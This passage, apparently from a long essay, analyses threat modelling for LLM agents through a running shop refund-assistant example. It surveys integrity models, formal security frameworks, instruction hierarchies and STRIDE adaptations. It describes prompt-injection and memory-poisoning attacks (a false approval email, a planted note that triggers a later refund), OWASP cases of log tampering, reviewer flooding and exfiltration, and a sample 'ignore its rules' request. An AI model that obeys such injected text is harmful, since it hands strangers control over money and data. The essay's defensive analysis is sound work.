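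*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with buffer overruns and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text ends up running as code in someone else's web page. Structural changes fixed each of these problems, while attempts to recognise malicious input failed. Parameterised queries work because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data. Nothing in English grammar marks a sentence as an order that a particular reader must obey.

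*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, reaches the same conclusion by looking at how language models work. According to the article, a database engine performs instructions and stores or uses data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to prefer instructions, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C also warns that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and that companies are now building language models into applications about as carelessly as they once built databases into websites.

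### What the model can tell about its own input

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does this the same way for the developer's instructions and the customer's email, so "refund" starts out as the same numbers in both. The model can learn to work out a token's source from its position or from labels around the text, but nothing forces it to use these clues, and an attacker can imitate some of them.

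Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Take some internal representation that is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. Even the best possible guesser gets its origin wrong with probability

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. So perfect recognition requires no overlap at all. For single tokens there is plenty. Across three tokenisers, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the vocabulary in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. For the deeper layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and support the assumption with measurements on a small Llama model.

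They add that training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same content. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory will be unaffected by irrelevant changes of encoding.

Finite training doesn't guarantee how any learned system will behave on inputs it hasn't seen, so the proof doesn't establish that a successful attack exists against every model. In Pant and colleagues' own test, two small models refused all five injected payloads. The theorem also excludes designs that enforce the separation, for example with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with an external program, such as a check in the harness, that decides which tool calls to allow.

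Researchers are also trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into models. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains a model on tagged input so that it executes only instructions that the tags explicitly invoke. Models currently tend to identify who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

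*How Agents Ask for Permission* merges data flow and control flow into "task flow", which is a reasonable response to all this. Of the 15 permission systems in that review that state a threat model, 12 aim to protect task flow as a whole and three only try to stop data from leaking out. Ten systems count the agent itself among the adversaries because even a benign agent can be fooled or make things up.

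In a data flow diagram, every arrow into the model may therefore carry instructions. The arrows out are less of a problem because a tool call has a fixed format, which an ordinary parser can read as reliably as a database reads a parameterised query. Parsing establishes exactly what the call would do, though not whether it is a good idea.

### A note that takes effect later

Suppose the shop gives the assistant a memory so that it can recognise returning customers. A customer writes a friendly email which says that the manager has agreed to refund orders delivered to 12 Hill Street without waiting for returns. The assistant saves a short note of this. At that moment the assistant is a subject, the note is an object, and the operation is a write.

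Six weeks later a complaint arrives from 12 Hill Street. The harness fetches the note and puts it in the context, and the assistant issues a refund because it reads in the note that returns aren't needed. Nobody has edited the note, and the access matrix records only that the assistant read it. Yet the note has functioned as an instruction, carried out with the authority of an assistant that an employee started that morning.

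*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) concludes that a message is not inherently an instruction or data, and illustrates this with the same message in two contexts. If the user has asked for a summary of some emails, a directive inside one of them is only something to report. The label "object" in a threat model therefore describes how someone stored the text, and doesn't determine how the text will affect an agent that reads it.

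The delay makes such attacks hard to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a planted document that alters an agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either end. Planting the text can also be easy. MINJA, one attack in the survey, got its text into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries, though that figure measures successful planting, not later harm.

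### Biba's rule and what it would cost

Access-control theory has a model for keeping unreliable information away from important operations. Kenneth Biba developed it for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Each subject *s* and object *o* has an integrity level, written *il*, which reflects how far people can trust it or how much damage its corruption would do. The strict version, which Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, identifies as the one people usually mean by "the Biba model", has two main rules:

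- *s* may read *o* only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*), so there is no reading from below.
- *s* may modify *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*), so there is no writing upwards.

Suppose information passes from one object to another through a chain of subjects of any length. Each subject must be at or below the level of what it read, and whatever it writes must be at or below its own level. The level therefore never rises along the chain, so nothing a low-level source wrote can reach a high-level object.

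In 1977, Biba treated executing a file as a form of reading it, because a program gets its instructions by observing the object that contains them. This was partly a convenience, since an operating system can let a program read a file without running it. The description is almost literally true of a language model, which receives instructions and data in the same input.

The shop could have two levels, low for anything a customer wrote and high for payments. An assistant at the high level may not open the mailbox, while one at the low level may read the mail but not issue a refund. The assistant's job is to read complaints and act on them, so it can't do its job at either level.

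Biba also described two looser policies. All three forbid writing upwards, and they differ in how they treat reading.

| Policy | Rule for reading | Effect on the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only from its own level or above | Can read mail or pay refunds, never both |
| Low-water mark | Anything, but the reader drops to the level of what it read | Can pay refunds until it opens the first email |
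| Ring | Anything, and the reader keeps its level | Can do the whole job, but must judge the mail for itself |

Under the low-water mark policy, a subject's integrity level after each read is min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*)). Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program could cut off its own access to objects it needed and recover only by restarting. David C recommends the same idea for agents, in a rule taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule is good for an assistant that summarises the news, but the refund assistant would drop to the privileges of a customer, which don't include issuing refunds.

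The ring policy is the most permissive and gives the weakest guarantees. Biba expected someone to verify that a program reading low-integrity input checked it properly. An agent that reads anything and keeps all its tools is in effect running under this policy, with a model in place of the verified program.

The approach remains workable because it gives low-integrity information a controlled way to lead to a high-integrity action. In Narisetty and colleagues' account of Biba's model for agents, this can happen only through endorsement by a trusted channel. At the shop, a low-level assistant could still do the tedious work of reading the email and filling in a form saying that order 18 never arrived. A short program would then check the carrier's record and pay, or an employee would review and approve the form.

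*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same approach to stored notes. A record's authority depends on its original source, and raising that authority requires at least two independent principals. Under this scheme, the assistant could still read the Hill Street note, but the note would not authorise anything.

Any such scheme depends on the labels, and Narisetty and colleagues consider how labels are assigned to be under-specified. Most systems that enforce labels assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the chat window and asks the assistant to deal with it, the system gives the email the employee's label, and all later checks rely on that wrong label.

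### Security that depends on context

Biba's model assigns an integrity level to each object, so an email from a customer has low integrity whatever the agent is doing with it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published by Siu, He and colleagues in March 2026, instead defines security as a property of an action in its context. The same command to delete a file, for example, can be routine cleanup in one context and sabotage in another.

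The context at step *t* is a tuple of six things:

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*auth,ₜ, *G*)

| Symbol | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The user's prompt | "Handle today's complaints under the refund policy" |
| *Tr*ₜ₋₁ | The actions and observations so far | Read an email, looked up the order |
| *M*ₜ | The agent's memory | Notes on returning customers |
| *E*ₜ | The state of the outside systems | Order records, payments made |
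| *S*auth,ₜ | The sources authenticated at this moment | The employee, the shop's own systems |
| *G* | The source permission graph | Who may access or influence what |

A source is anything that produces information, such as a user, a file, a web page, a tool or the agent itself. In the source permission graph, each source is a point, and an arrow from *s*₁ to *s*₂ means that *s*₁ may access or influence *s*₂. The graph is an access matrix in another form, but it avoids one of the shop matrix's omissions because the assistant is a point like any other, so arrows can lead to it. Lampson's cells could distinguish reading an order from changing it, but the graph as defined can't, because it records only whether an arrow exists.

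An action is secure if four properties hold. The framework illustrates them with a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

- Task alignment: the user's objective is one the agent is permitted to pursue, and the steps so far serve it. An agent that starts browsing flight prices has broken this.
- Action alignment: the next action serves the objective. Looking up the user's medical records in order to suggest a recipe doesn't.
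- Source authorisation: the inputs that acted as instructions came from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: the graph permits each piece of information in a tool call to flow from its source to its destination. Telling one user about another's grocery budget fails this test.

Attacks are then failures of particular properties. Indirect prompt injection requires two failures: the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A recipe page that tells the cook to bake at 350°F is therefore harmless, although it comes from a stranger and contains an instruction.

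Direct prompt injection is a failure of task alignment. An authenticated user asks for something that conflicts with the developer's instructions. For example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and explain the company's secret pricing algorithm, though an internal auditor might be entitled to the same answer.

In memory poisoning, text from an unauthenticated source enters memory and later causes a wrong authorisation decision. The framework's example is a stored claim that Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for a database, the agent acts as if the graph had an arrow that isn't there. The Hill Street note differs slightly because it corrupts the assistant's judgement of whether a refund fits the policy.

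### The refund assistant under the four properties

The assistant looks up the order and then calls the refund tool for both the honest customer, whose parcel the carrier lost, and the one who falsely claimed the manager's approval.

| | Order 18, lost by the carrier | Order 19, delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | holds | holds |
| Action alignment | holds, since the policy covers lost parcels | fails, since the policy doesn't cover this refund |
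| Source of the instruction | customer, not authenticated | customer, not authenticated |
| Data isolation | holds | holds |
| Result | secure | indirect prompt injection |

Unlike the access matrix, the framework can distinguish the two customers. It does so only through action alignment, because both requests came from outside and differ only in whether the refund was right.

The framework's test for action alignment also has a gap, because it takes the action, the steps so far and the objective as inputs, but not the state of outside systems. The test can therefore consider the carrier's record only because the assistant looked it up. If the assistant had relied on the email and paid at once, nothing in the earlier steps would contradict the customer's claim, and the test would have to treat the missing lookup itself as a failure.

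A more serious problem is that source authorisation can never change the result of the formula that combines the four properties. The formula requires action alignment, and it treats source authorisation as met if either each instruction's source is authenticated or action alignment holds. Anything that meets the action alignment requirement therefore also meets the source authorisation requirement.

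Siu and colleagues' formula would allow a violation described in one of their own examples. A recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the cooking assistant pays for the groceries with that card. The purchase serves the task, but they count it as a violation because only the user should choose the card.

The example is more convincing than the formula. It suggests asking who may choose each argument of a tool call, as well as whether the whole call serves the task. At the shop, a customer may choose which order a complaint is about, but the amount and the receiving account come from the shop's records. An analyst can write down these permissions for each tool without a formal model.

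### What a checker would have to know

The framework defines its properties using five oracle functions. An oracle here is an imaginary device that always returns the right answer, and defining one specifies what information a checker needs.

| Oracle | The question it answers | Why nobody can build it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| *H*ₚ | What objective does the user's prompt express? | Prompts are vague, and the answer is a matter of interpretation |
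| *H*_Tr | Do the steps so far serve that objective? | It takes judgement, and a model acting as judge can be inconsistent or fooled |
| *H*ₐ | Does this action serve it? | The same, and actions that are harmless singly can combine badly |
| *I* | Which inputs acted as instructions for this action? | Tracing a model's output to its causes is an open problem in interpretability |
| *L* | Where did each input come from? | Information mixes inside the model, so its later text has no clean origin |

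A further difficulty with *I* is that the framework defines an instruction as an input that caused an action, but causation is a matter of degree. Every sentence in a customer's email may make a refund slightly more or less likely, and the oracle has to classify each one as an instruction or not. Asking the model which instructions it followed might help, but it could give a plausible explanation instead of the real cause.

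Some harmful text contains no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) addresses this with a property called judgement integrity, which requires all of an agent's reasoning decisions to derive from the user's objectives. In its example, an agent reviews a scientific paper into which someone has inserted boastful language. The boasting gives no orders and adds nothing to the science, so it should not affect the review. A very sad letter from a customer could sway the refund assistant in the same way.

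Nobody can build these oracles, but Siu and colleagues compare them to the ideal functionalities of cryptography, perfect imaginary services against which cryptographers measure real protocols. The comparison is slightly too generous, because cryptographers can often prove that a real protocol is as good as the ideal one, whereas nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that judges refunds. A shop with an exact *H*ₐ would also have little need for the assistant, since it would already know whether any proposed refund was right.

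The oracles are more useful for finding gaps. An analyst can ask which oracle a product approximates and notice, for example, that a filter for suspicious phrases in incoming text cannot tell whether a phrase caused anything. The same exercise shows what tests leave out. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, current benchmarks don't specify who is authenticated, what objectives the agent may pursue or which flows of information are allowed. They also typically reset the agent between tasks, so they cannot detect a Hill Street note.

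The framework offers some evidence about which oracles matter most. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks against agents with tools, two defences that it classes as approximating *H*ₐ reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that only marked or repeated parts of the prompt, which it associates with *I* and *L*, reduced them by at most 28%. But one of the two stronger defences was a detector that scans for injected prompts, and the framework elsewhere classes such input filters under source authorisation. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. These results are better evidence that blocking works than that a particular oracle matters most.

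### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

A newer approach avoids judging objectives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the reference agent.

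Suppose Alice lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email says "send your calendar", and the agent complies. The agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the agent also sends a password reset code in response to the email, it is not secure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

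Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if by the first untrusted read the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the attacker fixes in advance when the model will obey, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol also notes that a monitor that refuses everything is trivially secure. The withdrawal rule is very close to Biba's low-water mark, now with a computer-checked proof, and has the same drawback of blocking legitimate actions after an untrusted read. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read once it has lost the tool for sending.

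One of the smaller but more practical results is that an approval should cover a specific action. If Alice approves a reply and the approval covers whichever message the agent sends next, an injected call can use up the approval to send private data, and Alice's reply never goes out. If the approval covers the exact text, an injected call can send only that text. Likewise, an employee at the shop should approve "$40 on order 18" rather than "a refund".

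The theory does not cover the refund fraud because it deals with leaks, and Dongol excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, so it has no reference agent for an assistant whose model chooses each step as it goes. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) addresses integrity with a related model. In its case study on payments to a list of accounts, the control stops an injection that pays an account outside the list but not one that pays a listed biller a second time. The fraudulent refund is the same type of mistake, since it is a permitted payment to a real customer who is not owed the money.

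### The principal hierarchy

Model developers take a simpler approach to deciding whom an agent should obey: they rank the sources of its instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls this ranking a principal hierarchy. Its three main kinds of principal are Anthropic, which has the highest authority, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar "chain of command", in which every policy and instruction has an authority level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec as platform, developer, user and then default guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and later instructions override earlier ones.

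A hierarchy settles many conflicts sensibly. If the developer has told the assistant never to refund more than the purchase price and an employee asks for double, the assistant follows the developer. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the assistant's mail, that instruction ranks below everyone else's.

The hierarchy doesn't settle what the agent should do with the lowest-ranked text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes an early version of OpenAI's specification, under which models were to treat any instructions inside tool outputs and attachments as information. That rule is right, but the refund assistant's job is to act on such information, and the hierarchy ranks an honest complaint the same as a false claim about the manager.

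Rank also doesn't determine permission. An employee outranks a customer in the assistant's instructions, but the customer should decide where their own parcel goes. The employee who asked for everyone's salaries was a legitimate user, and no higher-ranked instruction forbade the request, but they still had no right to the answer. The access matrix and the permission graph can express both cases, but a single ranking cannot, because rights depend on the object as well as the person.

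Text can also change rank as the assistant processes it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* formalises the order, from highest to lowest, as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool output. If the assistant repeats a sentence from an email in a reply, the sentence seems to return later as conversation history, one level above the tool output it came from. Conflicts between instructions of equal rank are also a problem. If two employees give the assistant opposite instructions about refunds, it can follow the later one, but that may not come from the person in charge of refunds.

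Finally, the model has to learn the ranking. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* reports that training on tasks with conflicting instructions made models more robust to injections in tool outputs. A threat modeller can reasonably count this training as making attacks less likely to succeed, but shouldn't treat the ranking as a trust boundary, because the same model applies the ranking and reads the attacker's email.

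## STRIDE and data flow diagrams applied to an agent, element by element

Most teams that threat-model an agent will draw a data flow diagram and go through it with STRIDE, as they do for their other software, rather than start from Biba's integrity levels or a source permission graph. This finds many threats to the refund assistant, and it is worth doing in full because it fails in specific places.

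### The diagram an analyst would normally draw

The conventional diagram has two external entities, the customer and the employee. It has two processes, the assistant and the refund service that pays out the money. There are four data stores: the mailbox, the order records, the assistant's notes on returning customers, and a log. Nine flows connect them:

- The customer sends messages to the mailbox, and the assistant reads them there.
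- The employee gives the assistant its task.
- The assistant looks up orders, writes notes and later reads the notes back.
- The assistant sends calls to the refund service, replies to the customer and adds entries to the log.

A single trust boundary runs between the customer and everything else.

The STRIDE-per-element table then gives 56 threats to consider: 4 for the external entities, 12 for the processes, 13 for the stores (including one extra for the log) and 27 for the flows. Analysts can deal with most of them without knowing anything about AI. For example, somebody could alter refund calls on the network or crash the mail server, and the usual remedies apply.

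### Spoofing, tampering and repudiation

Spoofing applies in the usual way to the employee's login, the customer's email address and the refund service, since a fake service could collect order details. The fraudulent email is harder to classify because it does come from the customer's own address, but its text falsely says that the manager approved a refund. An analyst therefore has to count a false claim about who gave an instruction as spoofing. The table doesn't help the analyst find this threat, because it lists spoofing under external entities and processes, while the claim is in a data flow and later perhaps in a data store.

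An agent's actions can also be mistaken for its user's. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, gives an example in which an indirect prompt injection makes an office assistant corrupt the company's customer records. The changes appear under the user's name.

Tampering normally means an unauthorised change, such as editing the order records. Here, though, the access matrix allows the customer to add a message, and the assistant itself writes the note about 12 Hill Street. OWASP describes a very similar case in which an attacker gets false refund policies into a memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents apply them. In another of its examples, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent expense claims. The agent flags them at first but adapts to what it has seen, and eventually treats them as normal and approves them. For any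 store that an agent reads, the analyst should ask what someone could achieve using only the writes they are allowed to make.

Repudiation requires better evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. A denial can be honest or false, according to teaching slides from Rose-Hulman, and the main question for designers is what evidence they have. Suppose the log records that the assistant paid $40 during the employee's session. The employee can honestly say that they never asked for that payment, and the entry doesn't show who did. Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends logging prompts and context as well as actions. It also recommends a signal when untrusted data influences an output, which is much harder because nobody can reliably trace a model's output to its causes.

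If an agent keeps the log, an attacker may also be able to use the agent to change it. In OWASP's expense example, injected text gets a logging agent to delete the fraudulent transactions. The shop can avoid this by having the harness write the log and giving the model no tool that changes it. Because the log contains customers' emails, it also needs protection as private data, and an agent later asked to summarise it may follow instructions in it.

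### Information disclosure and denial of service

The table will lead an analyst to the usual leaks, such as an order database that anyone on the internet can open. Leaks through the assistant's replies are harder to notice because replies normally contain order details, and the only problem may be that the order is someone else's. OWASP warns that an agent can get round the controls on individual tools by chaining them. In one of its examples, an office assistant searches its user's files for sensitive information and sends it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. Both actions are permitted. The table treats each flow separately, so it has no cell for the combination.

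Such leaks can happen without an attacker. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes a travel-booking agent that includes confidential travel data in its query to a vendor while looking for the best price.

Denial of service is mostly familiar, though a single message can now make an agent use a lot of computation or money. OWASP describes attacks that trap an agent in endless self-analysis. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, a set of scenarios for practitioners, includes an agent that repeatedly submits blockchain transactions and pays a fee for each. The harness can deal with both by limiting the agent's steps and spending.

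The table gives external entities only spoofing and repudiation. That is reasonable for people who only use the system, but an employee who must approve the shop's large refunds is part of its defence, and an attacker may try to overload or mislead them. In OWASP's expense example, injected text makes the agent send reviewers thousands of trivial requests until they approve everything, including the fraud. In its office example, a compromised assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user makes the transfer. The first attack is denial of service and the second is tampering, both aimed at a person. An easy fix would be to add both threats to the row for any human whose approval the system relies on.

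### Elevation of privilege through a passive store

The table assigns elevation of privilege only to processes. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains that a data store is excluded because it simply holds data, so it "operates at no privilege level".

That is true of the assistant's notes, which have no rights and never acquire any. But when the assistant reads the note about 12 Hill Street, it pays a refund that it would otherwise have refused. This raises the privilege of the customer behind the note, who has gained some control over the shop's money. An analyst who checks whether someone can alter, read or destroy the notes, as the table suggests, has no reason to think of this.

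A simple subtraction would supply the missing prompt. For each store or flow that the model reads, the analyst lists what the agent can do and removes whatever the author of the text could do anyway:

exposed rights = rights of the agent − rights of the text's author

A customer can only add messages to the mailbox, so a customer's email exposes everything the assistant can do: reading mail and order records, replying, and issuing refunds. An email from the employee exposes much less, since the employee can already issue refunds.

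The notes are harder to analyse because the assistant wrote them, and subtracting the assistant's rights from themselves leaves nothing. The relevant author of a note is the customer whose email led to it. This is another reason to record where stored text originally came from.

The subtraction only shows the analyst where to look and how much is at stake. It doesn't predict whether an attack will work, and an honest complaint exposes the same rights as a fraudulent one.

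### Whether ordinary injection already covers this

A security engineer could reply that STRIDE has always handled such attacks. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Elevation of Privilege (STRIDE)*, a list of standard threats and remedies, includes elevation "by changing the execution flow in a process", in which an attacker passes data into a process to change what the program does next. Shostack's card game for threat modelling has a similar card. Packt's *King of Elevation of Privilege I* explains that an attacker injects a command that the system runs at a higher privilege level. In both cases the data is harmless until a process mishandles it, so analysts record the threat at that process.

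This is correct about where to file the threat. The refund fraud belongs under elevation of privilege at the assistant, and the table has a cell for it. Kohnfelder and Garg already put untrusted data that runs as code under this heading in their 1999 memo.

The difficulty comes when someone has to fix the threat. Once an analyst has recorded SQL injection at the process that builds the query, a programmer can repair that process with a parameterised query, and it no longer matters who can type into the surname box, at least for this threat. Nobody can yet repair a model in the same sense, so the shop has to work on the text going in and the tool calls coming out. For that it needs a list of everyone whose text goes in, which is missing when the threat is recorded only at the receiving process. "Assistant: elevation of privilege by prompt injection" is true of almost every agent with tools,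 so it gives the shop little information about its own agent. In the Hill Street case the entry would help even less, because the attacker's email may be six weeks old by the time the assistant pays.

In Packt's example, an application server runs under an administrator's account, so the injected command runs with an administrator's rights. The remedy is to give the server's account only the permissions it needs. The shop has already done this for the refund assistant, but the assistant needs permission to issue refunds, so an attacker could still misuse that permission.

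Microsoft's engineers met an early version of this problem in classifiers. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) compares an input crafted to force a particular wrong answer with remote elevation of privilege, "since attacker is now in control of your model", but also says the result isn't necessarily an access violation or an elevation of privilege. Both statements seem correct, because the attacker controls a decision without gaining new privileges, and STRIDE has no separate category for that.

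### Redrawing the diagram

The most useful change is to draw the model and the harness as two processes. The conventional diagram puts both inside one circle marked "assistant", which hides the flow between them, even though that flow is the best place to check a tool call. With the flow drawn, the analyst can put a trust boundary across it and treat all of the model's output as a request that needs checking.

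The diagram then gains two more stores, because the harness puts their contents into the context. One holds the developers' standing instructions, and the other holds the tool descriptions, short texts that explain to the model what each tool does and when to use it. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) counts tool descriptions among the surfaces through which an attacker can reach an agent, alongside documents, emails and responses from other services. A description may come from an outside supplier, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Agentic Threat Modeling recommends treating every MCP server as a trust boundary.

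Each source of text gets its own boundary, and each flow gets a note of the principal on whose authority it takes place. For the refund assistant, the incoming text looks like this:

| Text that reaches the model | Whose words it may contain | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The shop's developers | The shop |
| Today's task | The employee, plus anyone whose text the employee pastes in | The employee |
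| Email | Anyone who has the shop's address | The employee |
| Order records | Staff and the carrier, plus names and delivery notes typed by customers | The employee |
| Notes | Anyone whose email the assistant has read | The employee |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever wrote each tool | The shop |

The rows to worry about are those whose middle column includes people who lack the principal's rights. Order records are easy to miss. A customer can type a sentence meant for the assistant into the delivery instructions box, yet a conventional diagram would put these records well inside the shop's boundary because they belong to the shop.

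The outgoing tool call also needs a principal. The harness should take it from the employee's login session, not from the model's output, because a fraudulent email the model has just read could cause it to output the wrong one.

It helps to distinguish boundaries that code enforces from boundaries that depend on the model. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) has analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. The term is useful if it reminds readers that such a boundary will sometimes fail. Labels around a customer's email create a probabilistic boundary, whereas a refund service that rejects payments above the purchase price creates an ordinary one. An analyst could use a different line for each, so that nobody thinks code enforces the labels.

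The larger diagram takes longer to analyse because it has three processes, six stores and thirteen flows, and the standard table now produces 80 threats instead of 56. Many will be trivial. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* reports the same problem with ordinary diagrams, where many or most of the generated threats aren't meaningful. A small shop could reasonably fill in the table above, apply the subtraction to each row, and spend its remaining time on the refund service.

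### What the published adaptations add

The earliest adaptations extended the diagram to cover what happens before anyone uses the model. Marshall and colleagues added training data and the systems that store it, and told analysts to assume that both the data and its supplier might be compromised. They paired machine-learning attacks with familiar ones so that security engineers and data scientists could talk to each other. For example, they compared targeted poisoning of training data to an attacker persisting on a trojaned computer, and the recovery of private training data from a model's answers to covert information disclosure.

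Mauri and Damiani published STRIDE-AI in 2021. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes it as centred on assets such as datasets and training environments. Both adaptations are useful to a company that trains models, but the shop most likely rents one, and the threat to it begins with an incoming email.

The STRIDE-AI that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz published in May 2026 is a different method with the same name. It keeps the six categories and gives each a meaning for AI:

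| STRIDE category | Meaning in the 2026 STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion, which recovers training data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass, such as a jailbreak |

This makes an easy checklist, but several of the new meanings are narrower than the old ones. A reply containing another customer's order is information disclosure even though no one has inverted a model. "Alignment bypass" suggests a model that produces forbidden content, but the assistant in the refund fraud performs one of its normal duties for the wrong person. An analyst should use the new meanings alongside the original ones.

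Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot built with Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about an imaginary company's products and had customers' emails in its context. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed the emails in labels, 15% succeeded. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the success rate fell from 75% to 10%.

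The experiment is weak evidence for the threat modelling method because it tested two common defences against injection, with no comparison group that used plain STRIDE. Reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model left its assigned role, revealed its instructions or wrote prohibited content, so the rates don't measure how often a harness would have executed a harmful call. The results by attack type must also be rounded, since 30 runs cannot produce exactly 85%.

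ASTRIDE instead adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context or memory, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. Nobody using the list can then forget these attacks. The disadvantage is that A overlaps with the six original categories, so the refund fraud is now both an A and an elevation of privilege. This happens because the original categories are defined by the kind of failure, while A is defined by the kind of system.

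Bandara and colleagues also built software to do the analysis, in which three models that read images examine an architecture diagram and a language model combines their findings. The researchers fine-tuned the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats labelled. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested remedies.

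That shows the model learned to apply the labels, but not that it finds the right threats in a real system. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the records for testing, but they report only training curves and example outputs, with no accuracy figure. The curves show signs of overfitting, which means the models did better on the diagrams they had trained on than on others. Their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" is much stronger than this evidence supports.

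MAESTRO divides the system by technology. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where users and businesses interact with agents. The analyst goes through each layer's list of threats, then looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, someone who breaks into an agent's container might use it to corrupt the agent's data store, and the bad data might then end up in the next version of the model.

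MAESTRO helps a team notice parts it left off the diagram, such as software libraries and monitoring tools. It is less helpful for classifying authority. Bishop Fox puts an agent that can improperly change travel approvals under layer 6 in one example and under layer 4 in another. The important fact is that the agent can write to the approvals database. Both placements are defensible, which suggests that this fact doesn't belong to any layer, but an access matrix would show it immediately.

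OWASP's *Agentic AI* considers STRIDE too rooted in traditional vulnerabilities to use on agents without extension, and recommends MAESTRO's additions. It follows no method itself because methods can put newcomers off. Instead, it provides a list of 17 threats and questions that lead to them, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. For the refund assistant, both answers are yes, which leads the analyst to goal manipulation and memory poisoning. The list is not limited to attacks, since one of the threats, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, can arise without malicious input.

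OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to groups of agents. OWASP (2025) also developed a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 contributors. Its top entry is agent goal hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. The refund fraud is close to this.

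Teams should cite these threats by name, because the same number can refer to different threats in different documents. In the December 2025 list, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents. In the case studies that Agentic Threat Modeling derived from the multi-agent guide, it is model inconsistency, where an agent approves a receipt once and flags the identical receipt the next time.

A team that has to satisfy an auditor can also use a table, described by Schneider, that OWASP published in May 2026. It links each of the ten risks to requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. OWASP warns that the linked requirements are relevant to a risk but may not be sufficient to address it.

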